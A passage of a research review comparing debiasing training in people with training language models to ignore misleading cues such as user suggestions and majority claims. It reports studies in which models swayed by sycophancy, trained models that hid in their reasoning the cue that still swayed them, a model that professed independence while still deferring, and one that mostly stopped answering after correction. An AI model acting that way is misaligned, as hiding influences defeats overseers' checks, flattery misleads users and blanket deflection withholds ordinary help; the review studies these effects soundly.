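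Until someone runs that experiment, the original analysis offers a partial answer. Mellers and colleagues compared scores within each question to account for differences in difficulty, and the benefit of training remained after they adjusted for how early people forecast and how often they updated. Training probably improved the forecasts, but trained people also revised theirs more often on average, so some of the gain may have come from effort instead of less biased reasoning.

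The tournament is also only a partial answer to Kahneman, because it gave the volunteers many cues to use their training. They had trained for exactly this task, could reread the course at any time, and saw their scores on a leader board. Each visit to the website reminded them to think like a forecaster. The results show that a brief lesson can help for months on real, difficult questions when people know that it applies, but not that it reduces overconfidence in other parts of life, such as planning a kitchen renovation.

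Doctors similarly know that diagnosis is the task, yet results in medicine are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about biases made fewer errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. In another study, teaching medical students to stop and check for likely errors did not improve their diagnoses. Both studies used written or computer-based cases, so neither shows whether the training works in a clinic.

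### Two reviews

Korteling and colleagues were more pessimistic. They reviewed twelve studies and counted only the Paris experiment as a test of real transfer. They judged the evidence insufficient to say that training substantially helps people make better decisions in real life.

They also misread that experiment as finding transfer in about 19 percent of the students, which they called too few to be substantial. The 19 percent is the relative reduction in bad decisions, and the experiment can't show which students benefited. Their count of one also depends partly on their definition, which excluded studies that aimed to improve judgment more broadly, such as Fong and Nisbett's work on the law of large numbers. It would presumably exclude the forecasting experiments too.

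Korteling and colleagues' stronger argument is that the game may have taught students only a specific routine, which is to look for evidence against a hypothesis when testing it. Confirmation bias also affects how people interpret and remember information, and the researchers suspect that the routine leaves these broader tendencies unchanged.

That may be true, but it matters less for step 3 than they suggest. If people learn a routine from cake recipes and then apply it to engine failures without a reminder, the routine is useful to learn, whether or not we call it a rule, as Nisbett would. The objection is much stronger at step 4, because a routine for testing hypotheses offers little help against an inflated asking price.

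Korteling and colleagues also rejected some weaker evidence. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, taught 154 people about ten biases. Four weeks later, 58 percent of those who had learned about the statistical biases through analogies said they remembered making a decision differently because of the training, compared with 32 percent of those who had learned definitions of the biases and strategies for avoiding them. Korteling and colleagues were right not to count these reports as transfer, because people who have put effort into a course have a reason to remember it as useful.

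The larger and more recent review is Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. It covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants in educational settings. Across the 41 studies in the main analysis, training reduced biases by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). At that size, the average trained student does better than about 60 percent of untrained students. Some biases, such as overreliance on representativeness, seemed hard to reduce.

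The effect of 0.26 is much smaller than the before-and-after figures for the intelligence games suggest, and even it may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every study as having an unclear or high "risk of bias", meaning flaws in a trial's design or reporting that could distort its result. Sala and colleagues could exclude the cognitive training studies with weak control groups and examine the rest, but debiasing research has no set of clearly sound trials to examine separately. There were also signs that some null results had gone unpublished. The figure mostly describes the tasks that the training targeted, so Swaryandini and colleagues leave open whether the gains extend to decisions outside the classroom.

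### How far the human gains reach

Training works at step 1, where people face the same bias on new items, though the average gain is probably small and the most effective laboratory games are unusual. Almost all the evidence on step 2, a new format, still comes from the laboratory, where people improved about as much on untaught formats as on taught ones. The racing case adds some support because both its format and its subject were new.

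The riskiest prediction of the narrow view concerns step 3, where Kahneman expected the effect of training to vanish without a reminder. That prediction has not held up well. In Paris, the effect was perhaps half to two thirds as large as on the questionnaires, and statistics students surveyed by telephone also used a rule without being prompted. But neither study involved a decision with real consequences, and the benefit in Paris may have been mostly short-lived. In the forecasting tournaments, people predicted real events and their gains lasted, but they had plenty of reminders. Moderate transfer at this step is more likely than not, but it is not well established, because no experiment has yet combined an unprompted decision, real stakes and a long delay.

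Field research provides almost no evidence on step 4. The Paris students improved on two biases besides confirmation bias, but the game had taught those as well. The only field evidence for step 5 is the gap in reflection scores, which may have existed before anyone played the game, and the many null results from cognitive training outweigh it. In people, a correction for one bias seems able to carry over to new subjects and settings, with some loss, but there is no good evidence that it reduces other biases or improves reasoning in general.

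## How far a correction spreads when a model is trained to ignore one misleading cue

Researchers have hardly tested whether correcting one bias in people reduces others, but they have tested this several times in language models. They train a model to ignore one misleading cue, usually a user's suggested answer, and then test it with cues that the training didn't include. This kind of test is step 4 on the five-step scale.

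The first attempts dealt only with users' opinions. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that Google's PaLM models rejected false sums when no opinion was given but accepted them when the user did. They reduced the problem by fine-tuning the models on artificial examples, built from public language tasks, in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. This method needs examples with known correct answers, which are hard to get for difficult questions.

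### Consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a method that doesn't need correct answers, because it uses the model's own responses as the standard. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with no cue, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option, such as "I think the answer is B".
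3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved reasoning and answer when it sees the question with the cue.

One of their examples is a question about an oil spill. Without a cue, GPT-3.5 reasoned that spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, and chose A. When the prompt favoured B, the model reasoned instead that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients. The training example pairs the prompt favouring B with the original reasoning for A.

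The cue points to a random option, so it is sometimes correct, and the model can't succeed by always rejecting it. The model should instead learn to answer as if the cue weren't there. This method teaches consistency rather than accuracy, so it reinforces the model's original answer even when that answer is wrong.

Chua and colleagues measured the effect with the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often a model gives a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it. GPT-3.5 gave that wrong answer 12.5 percent of the time by chance and 35.5 percent of the time when the user suggested it, so its rate was 23 percent. After training, it gave the suggested answer 15.6 percent of the time, for a rate of about 3 percent. Dividing the rate after training by the rate before gives a ratio of 0.14, where 0 would mean that the bias had gone and 1 that it had not changed.

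### Results on eight untrained biases

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 prompts containing a user's suggestion, half with written reasoning and half with only an answer. They used GPT-4 to reword the suggestion 64 ways and varied its position in the prompt. They also mixed in 10,000 ordinary requests to keep the model good at following instructions. They tested the model on different sets of questions, with 600 questions for most biases, and the cue always pointed to a wrong answer.

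A control model was fine-tuned the same amount on its own answers, but without any cues in the prompts, to show how much of a change comes from fine-tuning in general. The table gives each version's biased reasoning rate and its ratio to the original rate.

| Bias | Original | Control | Trained | Ratio, control | Ratio, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (the trained cue) | 23% | 16% | 3% | 0.72 | 0.14 |
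| "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50% | 39% | 17% | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Planted answer: the model appears to have already answered wrongly | 33% | 32% | 25% | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Wrong example: the prompt shows the same question with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Wrong argument: the prompt includes reasoning for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Black squares: a mark on the right options in the examples, then on a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
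| Hindsight: judging a bet by whether it won | 34% | 33% | 25% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14% | 12% | 6% | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Answer order: preferring one of two texts because of its position | 51% | 48% | 49% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43% | 38% | 27% | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Training against one cue reduced the other biases by 37 percent on average. The control's rate also fell, from 43 to 38 percent, so about a third of the improvement on untrained biases came from fine-tuning the model on its own answers, not from training against the cue. The remaining effect is still substantial, and the trained model did better than the control on every untrained bias except answer order.

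Similarity to the trained cue, a user's suggestion, poorly predicted how far the correction spread. Chua and colleagues thought the planted answer and the wrong example were probably the most similar, because both also state that a particular option is correct. The correction worked very well on wrong examples (0.29) but much less well on planted answers (0.74), where it did worse than on black squares, which don't express anyone's opinion. The researchers saw no obvious pattern.

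The researchers offered plausible explanations for the two weakest results, but their experiment didn't test them. A wrong argument may mislead the model by giving it faulty reasoning to copy, whereas the other cues mostly draw it towards an option. Answer order involves no misleading text, so having learned to ignore such text wouldn't help the model.

The average ratio on untrained biases was 0.63 when the training examples used many versions of the suggestion, but 0.80 when they used only one, which was not much better than the control's 0.88. This supports the prediction that varied examples help a correction spread. The number of cued examples mattered less. A model trained on only 2,000 of them, mixed with 98,000 ordinary examples, had a ratio of 0.66.

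A model whose cued examples contained only final answers still became less biased when it reasoned step by step, with a ratio of 0.70. The model had learned to ignore more than one misleading sentence, but not every irrelevant feature of a prompt. When Chua and colleagues gave it ten rewordings of each question, none of which changed the right answer, its answers varied slightly more than the original model's, as did the control's.

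The training had few side effects. Accuracy on questions without cues was 61.5 percent, compared with 62.9 for the original model and 61.1 for the control. But performance fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, which suggests some overcorrection.

### Newer models and the same cue

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but later studies show that consistency training still works on newer models when the cue is the same. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied Chua and colleagues' method to five Google models. The share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 67.8 to 79.5 percent in Gemma 3 27B and from 86.0 to 89.2 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was less sycophantic to begin with.

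The training responses have to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPT-3.5's responses instead of its own, the share avoiding sycophancy fell to 81.4 percent and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent. They also introduced a variant that trains the model to have the same internal activity with and without the cue, rather than to give the same written response. The variant reduced sycophancy about as much as the original method in most models, but it hardly helped Gemini.

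Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argued in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that fine-tuning on saved responses makes a model memorise their surface features. In their version of consistency training, the model writes a new response to the cued prompt at each training step. A frozen copy of the original model, given the question without the cue, then computes the probability of each word in that response. Training makes the model less likely to produce words to which the copy assigns a low probability.

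In three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the new method reduced the biased reasoning rate by 76 to 85 percent, compared with 36 to 72 percent for fine-tuning on saved responses. It also did less damage to other abilities. Fine-tuning on saved responses lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 percentage points on three general tests, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of the original.

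A correction can fail even when the model identifies the right answer, as one of their examples shows. The question was what raises the risk of lung cancer, and the prompt said that a leading expert favoured saturated fat. The version of Qwen3-8B trained on saved responses cited a study implicating high-dose beta-carotene supplements, identified the supplements as the supported answer, and then chose saturated fat because of the expert. The version trained with the new method chose the supplements.

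The comparison may somewhat favour the new method, because Han and colleagues trained it with a higher learning rate and more responses per prompt. More importantly, neither they nor Irpan and colleagues tested models trained against sycophancy on other kinds of bias. Han and colleagues tested them on new questions and new wordings of the suggestion (steps 1 and 2), and Irpan and colleagues tested them on new questions with the same kind of suggestion.

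Consistency training also depends on the model behaving well without the cue, because it reinforces any bias already in the saved responses. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* applied it to models that were already sycophantic and found that it made them more so, significantly with the variant that matches internal activity.

### Newer tests on untrained cues

Two studies from 2026 did test whether the correction spreads to other cues, and the results are less encouraging than those for GPT-3.5.

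In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reversed the direction of the original experiment. They trained models to ignore wrong arguments, the cue that the earlier correction had barely affected, and tested them on five other cues, including a user's suggestion. Chua and colleagues' method reduced the average influence of the untrained cues on Llama-3.1-8B but not on gpt-oss-20b, mainly because gpt-oss-20b became significantly more likely to stick to a planted answer.

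They also found that the method can hide a bias it fails to remove. In cases where a cue still changed the answer, both models mentioned the cue in their reasoning much less often after training, for both trained and untrained cues. This happens because the saved responses come from prompts without a cue and never mention one, so the model is trained to leave it out. A developer who checks the model's reasoning for bias would then find less of it than there is.

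To avoid this, Imran and colleagues proposed a form of reinforcement learning called "rate matching". The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. The reward pushes the model to give the answer the cue favours as often with the cue as without it, and does not directly constrain the reasoning. In both models, rate matching reduced the influence of cues that were not used in training, and the models mostly continued to mention the cues that swayed them.

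The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set on which these models were right less than a quarter of the time. A model that is mostly guessing will sometimes switch to the cued answer by chance, which makes a real change harder to detect. This may partly explain why the reductions were smaller than Chua and colleagues reported, though the researchers didn't check this.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran the most direct comparison in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models from 2024 with four consistency methods, all on the same 1,213 questions containing a user's suggestion. One method matches the model's attention, which is how it weighs different parts of the prompt; the other three are described above. The table shows how often a wrong cue overturned an answer that the model got right without it,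 for the trained cue and averaged over five untrained cues.

| | Gemma-2-2B, trained cue | Gemma-2-2B, untrained cues | Llama-3.1-8B, trained cue | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| Matching responses (Chua and colleagues) | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| Matching internal activity | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| Matching attention | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
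| Rate matching | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

Every method worked better on the trained cue than on the others. Rate matching spread furthest, although on Gemma much of its advantage came from an unrelated tendency to answer D. The trained model gave that answer to 54 percent of questions without a cue, and a model that favours D will tend to ignore suggestions of A, B or C. After Gupta and colleagues adjusted for this, rate matching did about as well on Gemma's untrained cues as matching responses did, but it kept a clear lead on Llama.

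Chua and colleagues' method reduced the influence of some cues but increased that of others, which the averages don't show. On Gemma, the influence of planted answers fell from 79 to 39 percent, but the influence of wrong arguments rose from 74 to 82 percent. On Llama, the influence of wrong arguments rose from 51 to 74 percent, which cancelled out the gains on other cues. The correction had spread best to wrong examples on GPT-3.5, but it brought no clear improvement on them in Gemma or Llama. So even if the average effect on untrained cues is positive, it is hard to predict which cues will benefit. The most consistent result for this method is that the correction spreads poorly to wrong arguments. Rate matching reduced their influence on both Gemma and Llama, so this limit doesn't apply to every kind of training.

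Gupta and colleagues' experiment differed from the GPT-3.5 one in ways that may have made the method look worse. They used far fewer training questions, always put the cue at the start, and had the models answer with a single letter instead of reasoning first. Repetitive wording is a less likely explanation, because their suggestions used 51 templates. The correction on Llama was also weak to begin with, so there was less of it to spread.

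On Gemma, the self-training control, which fine-tunes the model on its own answers without any cue, achieved two thirds of the method's reduction in bias on the trained cue. On Llama, it made the bias worse. Without this control, researchers could easily credit the cue training with a change that fine-tuning without the cue would also have produced.

All the tests described here of whether a correction spreads to untrained cues used GPT-3.5 or fairly small open models. They support some transfer to different biases, which the research on people has not shown, but the amount depends heavily on the model, the method and the cue. We don't yet know whether larger and more recent models would generalise better, because a stronger model might recognise what the cues have in common or might just learn the trained one more precisely.

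### Moving the cue

A correction can also fail on the trained cue if the cue appears elsewhere in the prompt. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the suggestion always came before the question during training. When they placed it at the end of the prompt, the methods that match internal activity and attention removed less than a tenth of its influence. Matching responses made Llama more susceptible to a suggestion in that position than it had been before the correction. Rate matching on Llama was much less sensitive to position.

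Gupta and colleagues compared suggestions that had been about equally persuasive before training. On Llama, matching internal activity removed 82 percent of their influence when they came before the options and 17 percent when they came after. Suggestions placed after the options are more persuasive in general, but that doesn't explain this gap, because the comparison controlled for persuasiveness. Whether the wording was familiar made little difference.

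This is a failure at step 2, where only the format changes and the bias stays the same. A person who has learned to disregard a colleague's guess would presumably not start following it again just because it came after the question. Developers can reduce the problem by varying the cue's position during training, as Chua and colleagues did. When Gupta and colleagues tried this with the method that matches responses, the correction worked on both models when the cue was at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it became only half as strong when the cue was at the beginning.

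### Correct suggestions

Most of these studies tested only cues that pointed to a wrong answer. A model that ignored everything its users said would do very well on such a test. Gupta and colleagues therefore also took questions the models had got wrong without a cue and added either a correct suggestion or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, correct suggestions had lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

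This result is to be expected when a model is trained to answer as if a cue weren't there, and it is less of a problem than it sounds. If a suggestion carries no information, ignoring it is right even when it happens to be correct, and a model that can't answer the question on its own can't tell good suggestions from bad ones. But real users often know something about their questions, and when a model's own answer is uncertain, it should give their views some weight. Consistency training doesn't teach it when to do so.

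Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by using the correct answers in training. They kept the model's response if it was right, replaced it if it was wrong and the suggestion was right, and dropped the remaining questions. The resulting models stayed more willing to follow correct suggestions but resisted wrong ones less, and were no better at telling the two apart. Relative to the benefit, this drawback was much larger than the slight overuse of the law of large numbers among people who had been taught it, although the tests differ too much for a precise comparison.

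### Later training

Gupta and colleagues also took models that had learned to ignore a suggestion, fine-tuned them briefly on ordinary instructions, and tested them for the bias again. The earlier research on later training had not included this test.

After further fine-tuning, the suggestion regained some of its influence on every corrected model. The Gemma models lost between 19 and 45 percent of their improvement, and the Llama models trained by matching internal activity or attention lost more than half. But the same fine-tuning made the original models more susceptible to the suggestion, so much of the loss came from a general effect of the extra training. After subtracting that effect, Gupta and colleagues found no clear loss on Gemma. The largest remaining loss on Llama was 16 percent, for the method that matches internal activity, and even that could be due to chance.

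This suggests that a correction can survive a small amount of unrelated training, though 125 steps is far less than a developer might use to update a model. But with some methods, the influence of cues the model had not been trained to ignore rose more than it did in the original model, so a correction's benefits for other cues may be easier to lose than its effect on the trained cue.

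## How far a correction spreads under reinforcement learning and taught procedures

Among the consistency methods, rate matching had the benefits that spread furthest to untrained cues. It used reinforcement learning instead of saved responses, so the training method may matter as much as the training material. Two experiments from 2026 tried other methods. One used reinforcement learning with a cue that was right exactly half the time, and the other taught models five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people.

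### A cue that is right half the time

A model may defer to majorities and experts because agreeing with them was often rewarded earlier in its training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the OpenAI researchers who studied personas, tried to remove this incentive in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*. Their method, Epistemic Independence Training, adds a remark such as "90% of people believe option X is better" to two-option questions. The remark supports the correct option in half of the training questions and the wrong option in the other half, so neither following nor opposing it makes an answer more likely to be right.

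The model writes eight responses to each question, and each response's score is the sum of three terms:

- **Format:** 0.1 points for showing the reasoning in the required form and giving a readable answer.
- **Accuracy:** 1 point for the correct answer.
- **Independence:** if the remark supports the wrong option, the correct answer earns another 0.5 points and the wrong one loses 0.5. If the remark supports the correct option, the correct answer earns nothing extra and the wrong one loses 0.3.

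One of their questions asks for the smallest perfect square with three different prime factors, and the options are 900 and 100. The answer is 900, which is 2² × 3² × 5², whereas 100 has only two prime factors. If the remark says that 90 percent of people prefer 100, a properly formatted response that chooses 900 scores 0.1 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.6, and one that chooses 100 scores 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. If the remark favours 900, the scores are 1.1 for 900 and −0.2 for 100. Training then raises the probability of the responses that score above the average of the eight.

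With these scores, a model that always answers correctly averages 1.35 points. A model that can't work out the answer averages 0.35 if it always sides with the majority, 0.53 if it tosses a coin, and 0.70 if it always opposes the majority. The reward therefore favours disagreement, even though the remark gives no information about the answer. If the majority is right with probability p, agreeing with it averages 1.5p − 0.4 points and disagreeing averages 1.6 − 1.8p, so agreeing scores higher only when p is above about 0.61.

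### New subjects and new cues

Wang and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on 4,637 questions in mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, with the majority remark as the only cue. They tested the models on 432 questions in biology, computer science, economics and health, so even the majority remark appeared in new subjects. The tests also included three untrained cues: a claim that experts recommend an option (authority), an irrelevant remark about something like a stamp collection (distraction), and a change in the order of the options (position).

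For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on the same questions, paired with examples of correct reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the test set. In the last three columns, the first number is for cues that favour the correct option and the second for cues that favour the wrong one.

| | No cue | Majority (trained) | Authority | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
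| 1.7B, original | 84.3 | 81.4 / 68.3 | 85.2 / 70.4 | 80.5 / 70.8 |
| 1.7B, fine-tuning | 52.1 | 55.5 / 59.8 | 51.6 / 44.5 | 65.6 / 51.6 |
| 1.7B, reinforcement learning | 85.1 | 85.2 / 78.4 | 84.2 / 80.5 | 81.9 / 77.1 |
| 4B, original | 77.0 | 83.8 / 70.1 | 82.5 / 73.1 | 78.8 / 45.9 |
| 4B, fine-tuning | 82.0 | 85.2 / 80.5 | 85.9 / 74.2 | 79.7 / 80.5 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | 84.4 | 91.9 / 83.3 | 87.9 / 75.6 | 77.5 / 85.0 |

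The gap between the two numbers measures how strongly a cue pulls the model. It measures bias better than accuracy with wrong cues does, because that accuracy also rises when a model gets better at the questions. On the 1.7B model, reinforcement learning reduced the pull of the majority cue from 13.1 to 6.8 points, the authority cue from 14.8 to 3.7, and the distraction cue from 9.7 to 4.8. Relative to the drop for the majority cue, the transfer ratio is about 1.8 for authority and 0.8 for distraction, which is strong transfer to different biases (step 4).

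The 4B model's results are much less clear. The majority's pull fell from 13.7 to 8.6 points, but authority's pull rose from 9.4 to 12.3. The model answered slightly more questions correctly when the authority was wrong, but its accuracy improved more on questions with no cue. Wang and colleagues count this as transfer because a wrong authority claim left 72.9 percent of the model's answers unchanged, up from 68.5 percent before training. That measure can also rise when a model's answers become steadier in general.

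The most striking result is on distraction, where the 4B model's accuracy with wrong cues rose from 45.9 to 85.0 percent. There are good reasons to doubt the size of this gain. The original model's distraction scores are nearly identical on the validation set, a separate group of 246 questions in the training subjects, which suggests that someone may have copied one set of figures into the other table. It would also be odd for a remark about a stranger's hobby to push the model's accuracy below the 50 percent it could get by guessing. On two other question sets, about medicine and everyday situations, the same training raised accuracy with distracting remarks by only 1.5 and 4 points.

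The training didn't help with answer order. When the correct option came second, accuracy fell from 47.7 to 40.9 percent for the 4B model and from 59.1 to 56.8 percent for the 1.7B model. Chua and colleagues' correction had also failed to spread to answer order.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training on two more models. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy with wrong authority claims rose from 19.9 to 38.3 percent, which was still worse than guessing but a larger gain than on the majority remark. Qwen3-8B gained 1.8 points with wrong authority claims but 3.0 points on questions with no cue. So the correction seems to have spread to authority claims in two of the four models and hardly at all in the other two.

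The cue's position in the prompt may be part of the reason. The majority and distraction remarks came after the options, whereas the authority claims were inside an option's text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Gupta and colleagues showed that moving a cue can make a correction fail even when the cue is familiar. But position can't explain why the authority claims' influence fell so much in the smallest model.

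### Reinforcement learning or better examples?

Wang and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning teaches surface patterns and fails to generalise. The results for their 1.7B model support this, since fine-tuning reduced its accuracy when no cue was present to 52.1 percent, barely better than guessing. The results for their 4B model mostly don't support it, because on the test set fine-tuning reduced the effect of the majority cue to 4.7 points, further than reinforcement learning did, and removed the effect of distraction.

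Results on the validation set were similar. With wrong cues, the fine-tuned 4B model scored slightly higher than the reinforcement-learning model on distraction (75.2 to 73.9 percent) and on the majority remark (72.4 to 68.7 percent). The reinforcement-learning model was clearly better only on authority (74.0 to 60.2 percent), and that lead shrank to 1.4 points on the larger test set. Both fine-tuned models appear to have lost their position bias, since each scored the same for the two positions to three decimal places on both sets of questions, but such exact matches are hard to believe.

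The researchers also read 50 responses from each method. Of the fine-tuned models' responses, 89 percent mentioned thinking independently, but only 12 percent included a check of the answer by calculation or logic, compared with 91 percent of the reinforcement-learning models' responses. For example, when the perfect-square question included the claim that 61 people preferred 900, one fine-tuned model wrote that popular opinion should not influence its judgment, then chose 100 without factorising either number.

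This is a good example of a model learning to sound unbiased. However, in the responses Wang and colleagues print, the fine-tuned models repeat many of the same stock sentences, probably picked up from the training examples. Better examples might have produced better reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

The idea that models memorise under fine-tuning and generalise under reinforcement learning comes in large part from a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues. According to *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), fine-tuning lowered performance on unfamiliar versions of that study's tasks by 8 to 80 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3 to 61 percent. Several later studies suggest that the training data explain much of this difference.

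Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), repeated some of the experiments. In one task, a model has to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The training prompts always counted jacks, queens and kings as 10, and a fine-tuned Llama model failed when a new prompt set their value at 5 or 7. When the researchers scored its answers by the old rule, its success rate was close to normal, so the model was still using the old values. Varying the values during training largely fixed the problem. When the training data combined varied prompts with worked reasoning, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on this task and on a box-pushing puzzle.

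Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning also tend to get different amounts of data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning generalised better when it used eight responses per question and fine-tuning used one. When fine-tuning used the same number of responses, about 138,000 including incorrect ones, it did about as well. Fine-tuning on a mixture of responses from two models did better still, but 90 percent of the mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning on it passed on the benefits of reinforcement learning more than it replaced reinforcement learning.

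How far training generalizes also depends on how long it lasts and how able the model is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics problems. One pass through the data brought little or no benefit in several other areas, but after eight passes the model's score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 percent. On the same data, Qwen3-1.7B gained little or got worse on every test and kept writing long answers, apparently imitating the look of careful reasoning. This resembles the difference between Wang and colleagues' two models, and suggests that a test on the smaller of those two is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

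Ren and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same questions and for the same number of training steps. Fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, although the two methods used different amounts of computation. However, fine-tuning on long reasoning also made the models more likely to reason their way to answering harmful requests.

These studies make it unlikely that reinforcement learning generalises better regardless of the data. But they trained models in reasoning skills, whereas a bias correction trains a model to disregard something. There is less direct evidence on bias correction, and it is somewhat more favourable to reinforcement learning. Rate matching spread further than imitating saved responses on Llama, and Epistemic Independence Training avoided the damage that fine-tuning did to the 1.7B model. A fair test would give both methods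 equally varied cues and equally good responses, then compare them on cues that neither had seen.

### Overcorrection

A model can also overcorrect and reject good advice. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the 4B model only on majority remarks that favoured the wrong option. The share of its answers that stayed the same when the majority was wrong rose from 63.6 to 84.2 percent. But when the majority was right, the figure fell from 90.4 to 71.2 percent. The model had apparently learned that the majority is usually wrong, which was true of its training data.

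The balanced training avoided nearly all of this harm. It kept 80.0 percent of answers unchanged when the majority was wrong and 89.7 percent when the majority was right. Including correct cues lowered resistance by about four points, but the benefit well outweighs that loss. A course for people could likewise include cases in which the first impression is right.

However, making the cue uninformative was not enough. Without the independence term, the model kept only 65.8 percent of its answers when told that a majority had chosen a wrong one, and rewarding accuracy alone barely changed the model. Wang and colleagues' central principle is that a model will stop using a cue that doesn't predict reward. Their results suggest that, at least over a short training run, the model also needs a penalty for following the cue.

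They also checked whether training had made the 4B model too sceptical of experts. Correct expert endorsements raised its accuracy by 7.3 points before training and by 12.7 points afterwards, which they take as a sign that the model verifies claims instead of rejecting them all. But they define independence as giving the same answer with or without the cue, and a model that did so would gain nothing from an endorsement. Together with authority's stronger pull on the test set, the result suggests that this model still relies on experts, perhaps more than before. It did not become too sceptical of them because training had barely corrected its authority bias.

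### Five exercises for reducing prejudice

Training can also teach a procedure explicitly, as debiasing courses for people do. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five exercises from a programme that the psychologist Patricia Devine and colleagues tested in 2012. The programme treats prejudice as a habit that people can break, and it produced a lasting reduction in implicit racial bias. Given a statement such as "Women are too emotional to be good leaders", the exercises are:

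- **Stereotype replacement:** explain why the generalisation is unfair and put a fairer statement in its place.
- **Counter-stereotypical imaging:** picture someone who contradicts the stereotype, such as Jacinda Ardern.
- **Individuation:** judge the particular person by their record instead of their group.
- **Perspective-taking:** imagine how a woman in charge experiences the remark.
- **Positive contact:** recall a good experience of working with someone from the group. (A model has to make one up.)

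Raj and colleagues wrote each exercise as three steps and gave it to models in three ways. They put an explanation or worked example in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples, or used guided revision. In guided revision, the model answers normally, then receives the question, its answer and the steps of an exercise, and revises the answer. A language model generated the training examples, which included no test questions.

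This experiment is about stereotypes, which are beliefs about social groups, rather than about errors of judgment such as anchoring or confirmation bias. It can show whether a procedure taught to people also works on models, but success with stereotypes wouldn't show that a model had become better at weighing evidence.

The table shows the average reduction in bias, in percentage points, across six measures from five standard tests of stereotyping. The revision figures are for prompts without a worked example.

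| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Guided revision alone | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Training and guided revision | 8.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Training alone helped very little. Of its 18 results, two clearly improved, both on the smallest model, and one clearly worsened. On the 70B model, all six worsened slightly. Adding training to revision helped the smallest model but not the two larger ones. The training lasted only 90 steps, so longer training might have helped more, as it did in Ren and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

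Revision worked much better, but on the two tests where 50 is neutral, it consistently pushed scores past 50. On one of them, the 8B model favoured the more stereotypical of two sentences 65.2 percent of the time before revision and 45.8 percent after. Raj and colleagues measure the distance from 50 in either direction, so they correctly count this as a large reduction in bias, but it also includes a slight overcorrection.

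The problem was more serious in a small test of open-ended writing, in which another model judged 50 of the 8B model's continuations of sentences about social groups. Training and revision together reduced the average harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 out of 6, but the model mostly stopped answering, with its score for refusing or deflecting rising from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2. Revision alone caused much less deflection but only reduced the harm score to 0.76.

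### From gender to other stereotypes

Raj and colleagues also trained the 8B model only on examples about gender and tested it on stereotypes about other subjects, such as religion, race and age. On average, all five exercises reduced bias on the untrained subjects. Positive contact worked best and stereotype replacement worst.

The largest reduction was 14.8, which the paper's abstract gives as a percentage and its introduction gives as percentage points. It is almost certainly a percentage, because the description of the calculation and the figure caption both refer to a percentage reduction relative to the original model. The original 8B model's bias scores average about 15 points across the five tests, so a reduction of 14.8 percent would remove about 2 points from a typical score, while a reduction of 14.8 points would remove nearly all of it.

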